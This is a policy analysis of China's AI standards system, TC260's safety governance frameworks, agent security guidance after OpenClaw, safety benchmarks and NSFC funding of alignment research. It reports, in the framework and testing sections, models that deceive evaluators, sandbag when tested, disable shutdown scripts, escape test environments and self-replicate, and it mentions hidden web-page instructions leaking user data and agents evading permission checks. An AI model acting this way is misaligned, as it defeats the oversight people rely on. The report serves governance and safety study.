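Even if the claim is correct, it is weak evidence that policy changed in 2025. A recommended standard usually takes more than a year to draft, and the risk management standard published in October 2025 had a plan number from 2023. Many of the standards issued in early 2025 probably began as projects that SAC approved in 2023, when Chinese companies were launching their first chatbots. The projects the government approved in 2025 would be a better measure of its priorities that year, and most of them would not have produced a standard by June.

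Tech Jacks Solutions goes further than Tse, saying that the 36 national standards of 2025 outnumber those of all previous years combined. This is false by the site's own total of 83, which leaves 47 for the earlier years.

Tse's claim could still be true on those figures. If 83 is the July total and all 36 of the 2025 standards came out in the first half of the year, then 47 standards date from earlier years. Tse would be right if at least 12 of those were issued before 2022, leaving no more than 35 from 2022 to 2024. The comparison with "all previous years" may have started as a careless restatement of the three-year comparison.

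Smart AI Trends' *China's AI Governance Surge* (2026), an investment blog post, changes the claim in other ways. It says that China produced "as many national AI requirements" in six months as in the three years before, and compares this to a "legislative sprint". "As many" is weaker than Tse's wording, but "requirements" is much stronger, because most of these standards are voluntary and none is legislation. The blog credits Concordia AI for the figure but cites it through Google News and an analysis on Lexology, a legal news site. An investor who read only this version might expect many new binding rules.

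### Series and guidance documents

The national series on large models, GB/T 45288, can count as one standard or several. SC42 plans seven parts. SAMR and SAC issued the first three, on general requirements, testing and service capability, in 2025. At the end of that year, the parts on computer vision and multimodal models were still being prepared as recommended standards, and those on code and speech as guidance documents. Counting the parts separately gives seven in total, five without the guidance documents, or three if only published parts count.

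The same choices matter even more for two groups of documents in SESEC's December report. The first is nine documents on AI agents, which are systems that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Seven of these form a series on how agents connect to each other. The second is a nine-part series on grading the intelligence of consumer devices, with separate parts for products such as televisions, glasses, speakers and earphones. All 18 were guidance documents in preparation.

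| Counting rule | Agents | Device grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every document | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Each series once | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Only GB and GB/T standards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are good reasons for each counting rule. The seven parts on agent connection cover topics such as identity codes, how agents find each other and how they call tools. A developer would probably need most of them together, so the series looks like a single standard. The parts of the device series are easier to use separately, because a television maker can use the one on televisions and ignore the one on earphones. Leaving out guidance documents follows the Standardization Law, but it omits much of SC42's current work on agents.

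Guidance documents can also make the total grow faster, because they take less time to write. SESEC reports that the planned drafting time was nine months for three guidance documents on industrial AI models, compared with at least a year for most national standards. Experts at the December meeting said that the agent and device documents might later become recommended or even mandatory standards. If all 18 did, a count of GB and GB/T standards would rise by 18, although none of the subjects would be new.

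### Titles, dates and replacements

Counting AI standards by title misses some and includes others that have little to do with how AI systems behave. CESI's slides list 22 standards for the use of AI in ports. Only five have "AI" in their English titles, and two more mention large models. The rest include rules for classifying port data and for dispatching vehicles. An AI system for running a port depends on the data rules, though they could reasonably be classed as ordinary information technology. A title search would also miss a planned identification code for humanoid robots, which SC42's group on robots and other physical AI systems discussed in December. But it would include GB/T 45087, which covers testing the performance of AI servers.

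A count that covers only half a year can depend on whether it uses the date a standard was issued or the date it took effect. The three generative AI security standards were issued in the first half of 2025 and took effect in the second half. Either date can be right, depending on whether the count is meant to show when the government finished its work or when companies had to act on it.

The sources disagree even about when the large-model series was issued. SESEC's December report says that the first three parts were officially published on 29 December 2025. But its July report had already described three large-model standards as published, and CESI's slides of 8 July give their final numbers, GB/T 45288.1-2025 to 45288.3-2025.

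The standards' numbers support the earlier date, since a standard gets its number only on approval and the numbers rise roughly in order of issue. GB/T 45288 comes before GB/T 45654, which SAMR and SAC issued in April, and well before GB/T 46347, which they published in October. The three parts of GB/T 45288 therefore probably came out by April. The December date might refer to the release of the full text or to a launch event, or it might be a mistake. Using it would move three standards out of the count for the first half of 2025.

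SAMR often announces standards in batches that combine several fields. On 2 July 2025 it announced twelve national standards, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standards for emerging industries* (2025). Seven covered AI, information technology and the internet of things, and the other five covered data centres, cybersecurity and software engineering. Readers of the announcement would have to look up each title to count the AI standards. Half-year counts could also differ depending on the date used. If SAMR had approved the standards in June, they would fall in the first half of the year by approval date and in the second half by announcement date.

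Replacements and conversions can inflate cumulative totals. SC42's planned national standard on how well companies adopt AI builds on an association standard from January 2025. A total covering both tiers would count two standards, although much of their content may be the same. In July, CESI also listed a sector-standard project for a specification on AI models that run partly on a device and partly in the cloud, and by December SC42 had a national project with almost the same title. This work is counted twice unless the sector project is removed from the list.

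Revisions can also make counts disagree. When a revised standard replaces an old one, the number issued that year goes up by one, but the number in force stays the same. Revisions made up more than two-fifths of SAC's October 2025 plan for all fields, but most AI standards are too new to have needed revision, so this has probably had little effect on AI counts so far. It will matter more as the first standards on chatbots and large models go out of date.

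### International standards led by China

The total of 78 international standards is also an imperfect count of AI standards. SAMR said in November 2026 that it had led work on 29 foundational standards, in areas such as data governance and security, and had coordinated 15 technical bodies in developing 49 for particular sectors. The sectors include smart cities and intelligent manufacturing, so AI is probably only one component of many of these 49 standards.

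The share of AI standards that China leads varies widely by organisation, according to older figures from CESI. In July 2025 China led nine of the 81 AI standards at the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, of which six were published and three were in development. The United States led eight and the European Union led 31. In one group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, China led 96 of 100 standards on multimedia uses of AI.

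The ITU group's count of 96 is higher than SAMR's count of 78 for all international standards, so SAMR must have excluded at least some of the ITU group's work. SAMR may have counted only standards at ISO and IEC, where SAC represents China. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published standards at the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee and were leading another five, so most of SAMR's 29 foundational standards must have come from other committees or started within the following year.

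China may not apply an international standard at home even when it led the work on it. SC42's members are planning a national standard on the risks of generative AI, which a Chinese-led ISO/IEC document also covers. Alibaba Cloud staff work on both. According to SESEC, an expert from the company told the December meeting that the international version's technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. The national version would borrow the international framework but change so much that it would not count as an adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national version first. The two documents would add one to each total, though only the national one would be written for conditions in China.

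### What a correct count cannot show

Even if SC42 published a full list with a clear counting rule and everyone agreed on the number, each document would still count as one, whatever its importance. GB 45438, the mandatory labelling standard, and GB/T 45654, which has a role in model registration, would each count the same as a guidance document on grading the intelligence of earphones.

Counting standards also misses changes within them. Cutting the required security annotations from 30% to 3% did not affect the number of standards, and neither did removing the "long-term risks" passage.

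The number also does not show why the government wanted the standards. SC42's plans for 2026 were to promote AI in manufacturing, make Chinese chips and software work together, and take a larger part in international standardisation. SESEC concluded that the committee treats standards as a tool of industrial and technology policy. A rise in its output may therefore reflect confidence in AI as a business. Numerical targets could add to the rise, since a committee that has to produce 50 documents has a reason to split one long standard into several.

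It is even harder to judge compliance from the total number of standards. For a voluntary standard on servers or device grading, useful evidence would include how many companies declare that they follow it and how their products perform in tests. The 2024 guidelines set a target for the number of standards and another for more than 1,000 companies to take part in publicising and implementing them. A company could help meet the second target by sending staff to a training event.

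## What the safety standards and drafting plans cover

Only a small share of China's national AI standards deal mainly with safety, and how small depends on what *anquan* means. The sample used here starts with the 35 national standards and projects that SESEC's December 2025 report on SC42 lists by number and title. Because SC42 leaves most safety work to TC260, the sample also includes four national standards from the cybersecurity side: GB/T 45654 on generative AI services, its two companions, and GB 45438 on labelling. Some of these 39 documents are in force, and others are still drafts.

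### Thirty-nine standards by subject

Each document goes in one class, based on the main subject of its title. A document mainly about safety, security or risk goes under safety, even if it also concerns data or models. Documents on labelling AI content also go under safety, because labelling is meant to stop that content from misleading people. The classification excludes sector standards and proposals without a plan number.

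| Class | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and chips | 0 | 0% |
| Data | 0 | 0% |
| Models | 11 | 28% |
| Agents and robots | 13 | 33% |
| Consumer devices and industry uses | 10 | 26% |
| Safety and security | 5 | 13% |

The two zeros are misleading. The sample omits the guidance documents that SC42's chip group is writing, because SESEC does not list them by number, and it also omits older standards on AI servers and computing devices. The data class is empty because the sorting rule put two documents on data for robots under robots and TC260's two standards on training data and annotation under safety. Moving all four would raise data to 10% and cut safety to 8%. The percentages describe these 39 documents and may be far from the shares in the national system as a whole.

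The meaning given to *anquan* changes the result even more:

| Meaning of *anquan* | Documents that count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI safety only | None | 0% |
| Managing AI risks, without standards on content and its data | GB/T 46347 on risk management | 3% |
| Safety, security or risk as the main subject | The above, the three generative AI standards and the labelling standard | 13% |
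| Any safety or security function | The above, three parts of the large-model series and two documents on agents' identities | 26% |

The last row is generous but defensible. CESI told SC42's members that the large-model series should help ensure that models are safe as well as capable, and a reliable identity code makes it harder for one agent to impersonate another. An analyst could therefore correctly report either that a quarter of these standards concern *anquan* or that none concern frontier safety.

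### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has dealt with frontier risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September during national cybersecurity week. Version 1.0, from 2024, divided risks into weaknesses in the technology, dangers in its applications, and indirect effects on society. According to Geopolitechs, this version listed access to knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons among the application risks. It included loss of control among the indirect effects, as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware.

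Version 2.0 went further on weapons, with a warning that Sheehan and Singer call perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training. TC260 worried that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering. It proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data, but this would not stop a model from retrieving such material after training.

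Version 2.0 recommended guarding against loss of control by having humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also contained what Sheehan and Singer consider the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. A flaw in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can train a malicious model more easily if they start from an open one. TC260's only countermeasure was better assessment of how flaws spread, which does little to stop someone from deliberately removing a model's safeguards.

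TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a much more immediate risk. The preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities, refusing users' instructions and acquiring system permissions without authorisation as weaknesses of current models. A box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. It attributes these cases to industry reports without naming the models or developers, so it is evidence that the drafters follow such reports, but not that Chinese institutes found the behaviour themselves.

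Version 3.0 has a separate section on cyberattacks. It covers attackers who need only give instructions in ordinary language, and defences that fail because they depend on fixed rules. It also covers agents that start attacking systems on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, so the section is also partly about loss of control.

The drafters now compare the weaknesses of open models with those of closed ones. Users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. But a closed model's safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit, and users cannot adjust them. This comparison treats open models more favourably than a list of their risks alone would, and it suits China, whose leading developers publish many of their models' weights.

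Version 3.0 also calls for work on shared norms for "catastrophic risks" from AI. Four days before the release, Concordia AI published a brief whose headline featured the CAC's warnings about loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

The framework's concept of *anquan* is still broad. Its list of risks includes both deceptive models and foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. An American reader would probably consider the first an AI safety issue and the second a trade policy issue.

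TC260 released all three versions as technical documents in its own name, not as standards, so they have no GB number and did not need SAMR's approval. They are written as advice. They recommend circuit breakers, for example, but a company cannot pass or fail that recommendation until someone defines when a breaker must trip and how to test it. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but called it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. This gives companies a reason to follow it before any standard exists.

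Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because the first version had already led to Chinese standards. They also noted that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic event instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later. TC260 publishes the framework in English as well as Chinese, and version 3.0 came out shortly before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, which could suggest a foreign audience. The timing is weak evidence of diplomacy, however, because the previous two versions also appeared in the second or third week of September.

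Comparing the versions helps track what officials are paying attention to. Within two years, a vague scenario about self-aware AI became a list of specific behaviours that researchers can test for. The texts do not show how developers behave, however. Version 2.0 acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei among other organisations, but readers cannot tell from this whether either company has installed the controls that version 2.0 recommends, or would use them if that meant taking a popular product offline.

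### The plan for turning the framework into standards

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. The list, called the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), covers existing standards and ones still to be written. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 had completed some of the items on labelling AI-generated content by October 2025. It finished these quickly, but it had been working on labelling before the list appeared.

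TC260's other projects on AI safety have reached very different stages:

| Subject | Type of document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI content | Mandatory national standard | In force since September 2025 |
| Generative AI services, training data and annotation | Three recommended national standards | Issued in April 2025 |
| Emergency response | Practice guide | Published in September 2025 |
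| Security of AI applications in general | Practice guide | Draft, January 2026 |
| Grading of AI applications by risk | National standard | Call for drafters in September 2025, still a priority in April 2026 |
| Safe use of OpenClaw | Practice guide | Draft, spring 2026 |
| Security framework for agents | National standard | In drafting, spring 2026 |

Practice guides rank below national standards. TC260's secretariat describes them, in the preface to its draft guide on AI applications, as technical documents that publicise standards and give practical advice. The organisations that drafted the guide include two of China's largest banks and state bodies for health, education, transport and emergency management. They are mostly users of AI, so the guide probably focuses more on how a hospital or bank should deploy a model than on how a laboratory should train one.

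The grading project could matter more for frontier safety. Version 2.0 of the framework proposed grading a system's risk by its level of intelligence, its use and the scale of its use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five resulting levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard ten days after the framework's release. If the standard keeps the top level, its drafters will have to decide which systems belong there, and a powerful general model could qualify on all three criteria. But if they define the levels around critical infrastructure and large numbers of users, an unreleased model with dangerous abilities might receive a low grade.

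By spring 2026, TC260 had not revised the Standards System to match version 2.0 of the framework, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The official announcement of version 3.0 in September, carried in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), did not mention a revision either. The public plan for carrying out the framework therefore lags far behind it, especially on frontier risks, because the newer versions added most of the detail on them.

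### The AI safety working group

The duties of WG9, the AI safety working group that TC260 announced on 20 March 2026, include revising the list. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Lab and is the only one of the group's five leaders who heads a laboratory that develops advanced models. The four vice-chairs all come from state institutions: Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

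At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results. Four days later TC260 published its six priorities for 2026:

- security classification and grading of AI applications
- assessment of how mature an organisation's AI security is
- security of human-like interactive services
- safety of agents
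- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of these is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. A standard on agent safety could cover loss of control, and one on guardrails could cover biological weapons, but it could equally be about blocking political content. The third priority follows the government's agenda closely. Six days after TC260 published the list, the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the regulation bans virtual partners for minors and took effect on 15 July. A regulation like that needs technical standards almost at once. No Chinese rule yet requires companies to test whether a model would resist being shut down, so Zhou's interest in frontier risks may take longer to show up in WG9's standards.

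WG9 has also admitted Concordia AI, an organisation that specialises in frontier safety, as a member. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, is one of the most detailed English-language sources on TC260, and its publisher now participates in the committee's work.

### OpenClaw and the guidance on agents

Agents became a priority partly because of OpenClaw, an agent program that spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February, MIIT warned through its software vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions in a web page could make OpenClaw leak a user's data, and that the program might misinterpret what the user wanted. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published guidance playfully titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

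TC260's draft practice guide on OpenClaw covers its installation, configuration, use and removal, and the choice of cloud service to run it on. The AI Industry Alliance began testing the cloud providers. Both responses focus on deployment, which is sensible for a program that people were already installing on computers full of private files, but neither addresses whether the underlying model is trustworthy.

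TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents in general. It identifies 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposes eight new standards. Six are priorities for the next one to two years, starting with a general security framework and including standards for testing, connections between agents, and collaboration among several agents. AI Safety in China found that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, although its measures for limiting autonomy and intervening in a running system suggest some concern about loss of control.

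Those measures show how standards could come to cover frontier safety without using the term. A rule that an agent must ask permission before using a new tool protects a company's files today. The same rule would restrict a more capable model that tried to gain access for its own purposes, at least until the model learned to evade the check. Work on agents' risks is further along than work on any other frontier concern in the framework, since Version 3.0 includes an appendix on managing them and standards have been proposed.

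The quick response to OpenClaw also shows that Chinese standard-setters react more to a popular product with visible flaws than to abstract discussion of autonomy like that in two earlier frameworks. Drafting on agent security had begun before the program became popular, but the warnings, guides and tests came within about two months of each other. Frontier risks rarely provide such a trigger, since preparing for them means acting before the first serious incident.

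### Risk management and emergencies

GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing an organisation's ability to manage AI risks, is SC42's main contribution to this field. According to SESEC, the drafters took their description of the risk management process from the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, but the Chinese standard is neither an adoption nor a modification of it. They added their own model of risk elements, risk levels and required capabilities, with a quantitative method for calculating a product's level. Developers, users and outside assessors can apply the standard.

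The standard is useful for frontier safety only if the assessor includes frontier risks in the assessment. A developer with good procedures for handling complaints and data leaks could show considerable capability in risk management without ever checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. SESEC presents the standard as part of SC42's response to the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025, which called for trustworthy AI. But the project began in 2023, so the plan can't be why SC42's members decided to write the standard, though it may explain why SC42 promotes it now.

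TC260's emergency response guide of 22 September 2025 applies established cybersecurity practice to AI services. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident: harmful content, data security breaches, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Companies grade incidents on four levels, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss, and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second highest.

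Under the guide, providers should form a response team, run drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, suspend the service if necessary, and report significant incidents to regulators. But the guide does not cover loss of control, and of the most dangerous kinds of misuse, it mentions only cyberattacks. For instance, a chatbot that shares hacking techniques counts as a content incident. The same committee, TC260, had raised the danger of AI escaping control one week earlier in version 2.0 of the framework, which includes circuit breakers for extreme situations.

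The omission may matter less than it seems. A company that has practised shutting down a service after a data leak is better prepared to shut down a misbehaving model, and companies can report extraordinary incidents to regulators through the same channel they use for ordinary ones. But the guide is written for providers of AI services, and a model might first show signs of evading control during training, when there is no public service to suspend.

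### The ISO/IEC proposal

The Chinese-led international document on generative AI risks, ISO/IEC TS 25568, will be a technical specification, which has less weight than a full international standard. Its planned Chinese counterpart was still a proposal in December 2025, when discussion of it took up most of the meeting of SC42's group on trustworthy AI. Those who wanted to publish the national version before the international one hoped to set early rules at home and gain a first-mover advantage.

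An early national standard could overlap considerably with GB/T 45654, which already covers generative AI services for the public. SC42's version might add something if it gave companies a method for finding new risks, since GB/T 45654 uses a fixed list of 31. If the drafters only reorganised that list, the new standard would add no protection. The international text is weak evidence of what they will choose, because they plan to change so much of it.

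### Tests for frontier risks

The closest thing to an official Chinese test for frontier risks is the frontier category in CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, from February 2026. It covers deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and models' self-awareness. The new version also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy, finance and transport.

CAICT's published results are much narrower. Its first results of 2026 covered on-device agents, which rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to plan or carry out an unsafe task. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and *AI Safety in China #26* said it was unclear when the rest would follow. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, highlighted several tests, including those for AI smartphones,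 coding models and platforms for developing large models. Another test, on the "autonomy rate" of AI coding, might be relevant to frontier safety, depending on whether CAICT treats more autonomy as a danger or an achievement.

In July 2025, CAICT tested the safety of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT deserves credit for publishing such poor ratings for leading Chinese companies, but it withheld the names of most of the models. Customers therefore could not tell which two were high-risk, and the companies had less reason to fix them. The tests are also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

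One state-affiliated think tank has treated loss of control as a more distant concern. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank's report on AI safety acknowledged the risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank's tests also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The ranking predates version 3.0 of the framework, whose drafters considered self-improving AI more urgent.

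MIIT is building a second benchmark through another of its institutes. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The new benchmark will probably help companies comply with that standard, and could fix one of the standard's weaknesses by using common questions instead of ones that each company writes for itself. But it will not test for loss of control or for help with weapons unless its designers go beyond the standard's list.

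Tests for these dangers already exist in China outside the standards system. Shanghai AI Lab examined whether agents copy themselves without instructions and found a tendency to do so in more than half of the 21 language models it tested. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors frontier risks, and reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. TC260 could build on existing tests, and because Shanghai AI Lab's director heads WG9, it has easy access to people who know how to run them.

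Regulators could also require such tests without waiting for a new standard, but they have not done so. In an interview summarised in Ding's newsletter, Zhang Linghan, one of the drafters of GB/T 45654, said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Instead, the system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. After version 3.0 of the framework was released, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed professionals to regularly test safety guardrails and check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Wang's centre had helped draft the framework.

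## How the state funds AI safety research

Since Chinese regulators do not require developers to test frontier models for deception or loss of control, research on such tests depends on people who choose the subject and find money for it. Public money can reach them in four ways:

| Channel | How a researcher gets the money | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive grants | Applies to NSFC with a project of their own design | Calls, guides and the titles of many grants |
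| National mission programmes | Joins a team bidding to carry out a task the state has specified | Notices of calls, but not always the topics |
| Block funding | Works at a laboratory that a government supports as an institution | The laboratory's leaders and papers |
| Local government money | Applies to a province or city | Calls, and sometimes lists of winners |

Most public evidence comes from funding calls, which show what officials were willing to fund before anyone had applied. Only awards show who received the money, and outsiders may learn nothing about the research beyond the award's title.

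### How NSFC awards a grant

NSFC's science fund has a budget of 41.86 billion yuan (about $6.15 billion) for 2026, according to CGTN (2026). The foundation expects to support more than 69,560 projects this year, as Jin reported in *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*. It runs one main application round a year. In 2023 the round lasted from 1 to 20 March and covered most types of grant, including the General Program, in which researchers choose their own topics. NSFC publishes separate guides for other types, as it explained in its 2023 notice, *关于2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告*. The calls that mention AI safety have such separate guides.

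Researchers apply through a host institution, usually a university or research institute registered with NSFC, which checks the application and later supervises the project. NSFC staff reject applications that break the rules, and experts in the field review the rest. In 2023 staff rejected 1,485 of 316,982 applications, less than 0.5%, according to Hao, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请、评审与资助工作综述*. Expert reviewers therefore do nearly all the selecting, so a proposal on loss of control over AI needs reviewers who consider it serious science.

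The sums in NSFC's calls cover only "direct costs", meaning equipment, running expenses and labour. When a project ends, NSFC publishes the full final report. These reports are better evidence of what a grant paid for than the call, but they come out years after it.

About 96% of the applications that Hao and colleagues counted were submitted in NSFC's main round, where a researcher can propose a project on deceptive models without waiting for NSFC to request research on that subject. A list of calls for safety research could therefore miss most of the safety research that the foundation supports.

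### The special programmes of 2023 and 2024

NSFC uses special programmes to fund chosen subjects outside its main round. In January 2024, Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* cited Concordia AI's finding that the Chinese state had yet to make a major investment in safety research. It also mentioned, as a possible change of direction, a grant programme for "generative AI safety and evaluation" announced in December 2023.

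That programme was almost certainly the one NSFC called "Basic Research on Generative AI". Hong Kong Baptist University, which circulated the call to its staff, lists it among NSFC's special programmes for 2023. Safety and evaluation were only two of its six topics:

- how new abilities emerge in generative models
- more efficient neural network architectures
- efficient training and use of large models
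- values and safety alignment
- automatic evaluation of what models generate
- models for particular industries and professions

In its call, NSFC asked for alignment methods that make models follow human values, work in new situations and withstand attack. This is recognisably AI safety research and could help with frontier risks. The evaluation topic was broader, covering harmlessness as well as factual accuracy, logic, usefulness and the handling of long documents.

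NSFC planned to fund six one-year projects at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each. If it chose one project per topic, alignment received 500,000 yuan. Applications closed on 22 January 2024 and the research was due to start on 1 March, which left less than six weeks for review.

Special programmes are not always this small. At about the same time, NSFC offered roughly 3 million yuan each for seven projects on integrated circuits, to run for three years. It also planned about four projects at 2 million yuan each on large models in business administration, including human resources and auditing, according to Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' notice, *关于申报2023年度国家自然科学基金“基于通用大模型的工商管理前沿科学问题研究”专项项目的通知*. NSFC may have intended the generative AI programme as a quick pilot, since a year is very short for basic research. But the programme was NSFC's first call to name the alignment of large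 models, and it offered each project a quarter of the funding planned for each business administration project.

The next special programme, "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence", was much larger. In its guide to the 2024 programme, NSFC set aside 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 projects, averaging 2 to 3 million yuan each over two years. Four of the twelve topics concerned data, five concerned generative AI technology, and three came under "AI governance and safety". If the money were split evenly among topics, the three safety topics would receive 8.75 million yuan, nearly three times the whole budget of the earlier generative AI programme. NSFC did not fix each topic's share, so the actual figure depends on which proposals won.

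The three safety topics mix several meanings of *anquan*:

| Topic | Work closest to frontier safety | Other work under the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy evaluation of interaction between people and AI | Measuring the risks of single agents and groups of agents | Privacy, and methods of attacking models |
| "Intrinsic safety and controllability" of models | Finding and correcting abnormal behaviour | Watermarks and fingerprints to protect a model's copyright |
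| Identifying generated content and aligning values | Principles of safety alignment, and red-teaming | Detecting AI-generated content, and fairness |

A team did not have to cover everything under its topic. With a grant for "intrinsic safety and controllability", it could work mainly on copyright or study why models behave unpredictably. The topic list therefore shows that NSFC wanted research on alignment and the risks of agents, but not how much of that research took place.

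The safety topics can be hard to find in English. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024) lists all three, but under the heading "Intelligent decision theory and key technologies in complex manufacturing processes", which seems to be left over from a notice about another programme. The same page translates *anquan* as "safety" in one paragraph and "security" in another.

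NSFC required applications to describe tests on Chinese hardware and software and plans for releasing algorithms as open source, which served goals other than safety. Only people with a senior academic title could apply, which excluded postdoctoral researchers and students. Nobody who had won an NSFC grant of 2 million yuan or more that year could lead a project. This last rule may have helped newcomers to the field, but the timetable gave a clear advantage to groups already working on alignment. NYU Shanghai publicised the call on 19 November, and NSFC stopped taking applications on 10 December. The projects run until 31 December 2026.

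### The plan for explainable AI

NSFC's major research plan on explainable and generalizable AI has run for longer than either special programme and offered more money in some years. The plan's guides devote very little space to detecting deception by models, although researchers might be able to detect it if they could explain how a model reaches its answers.

| Guide | Projects planned | Yuan per project | Duration | Total if fully awarded |
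|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25–30 small, 6–8 larger | 800,000 and 3 million | 3 and 4 years | 38–48 million |
| 2025 | About 15 small, 6 larger, 3 "integration" | 400,000, 3 million and 8–12 million | 3, 4 and 4 years | 48–60 million |
| 2026 | About 5 larger, 4 "integration" | 2 million and 3–5 million | 3 years | 22–30 million |

The 2023 guide comes closest to naming safety. NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) lists 18 topics, one of which is privacy-preserving machine learning. Most of that topic concerns encryption, but it includes defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). A backdoor could make a model behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so methods of finding and repairing backdoors are useful for frontier safety. NSFC offered about 800,000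 yuan for each project of this size, which applicants could also spend on encryption.

None of the 17 topics in NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) is mainly about safety. Several cover basic questions about how large models learn and reason, such as why abilities appear suddenly during training. The answers could eventually help predict dangerous abilities, though NSFC's stated interest was in accuracy, efficiency and generalization. Elsewhere in the guide, "explainable" refers to uses of AI in science. One topic is explainable methods for chemical reactions, and another is a model that diagnoses rare diseases and gives doctors a basis for the diagnosis.

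NSFC's 2026 guide has 11 topics, again with no safety heading. An integration project on "world models", which predict how a physical environment will change, includes assessing uncertainty, planning within risk limits and making safe decisions. NSFC wants teams to test these models in robots. The safety problem here is more about robots dropping or hitting things than about models escaping human control. Another topic covers the theory of how neural networks train, including sudden failures in training, and aims to design better architectures.

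Most of the other topics apply AI to science and industry, such as designing fusion reactors and developing aircraft engines. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises Rebecca Arcesati's analysis of what appears to be the same call. Arcesati, of the German think tank on China MERICS, emphasised fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and described the individual sums as relatively modest but part of a systematic effort to use AI in research.

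The plan's total fell by about half between the 2025 and 2026 guides. The small exploratory projects disappeared, while the number of integration projects rose. Long programmes often move from many small grants to a few that combine earlier results, so the fall is poor evidence that NSFC lost interest in explainability. The word "explainable" in the plan's name is not enough reason to count the whole plan as AI safety funding.

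### National mission programmes

Unlike an NSFC grant, the national major science and technology programme on new-generation AI funds tasks specified by its project office, and teams compete to carry them out. The office opened its first call for 2025 projects in November 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). The first call for 2026 projects followed in June 2026.

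The programme office's guide for 2026 sets four research directions and six tasks, each lasting two years. The first task is to build AI agents for science that can form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. Teams must also connect these agents to a larger system that can schedule them automatically and run them safely. This safety requirement is part of a project to build more capable agents, so it differs from a grant to study their dangers, although some of the work may overlap.

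The programme aims to make China a world leader in AI, expand the use of AI in the economy and national defence, and establish fairly complete laws and ethical norms for it. The guide's title refers to "open projects", which suggests the office may also assign some work without an open call.

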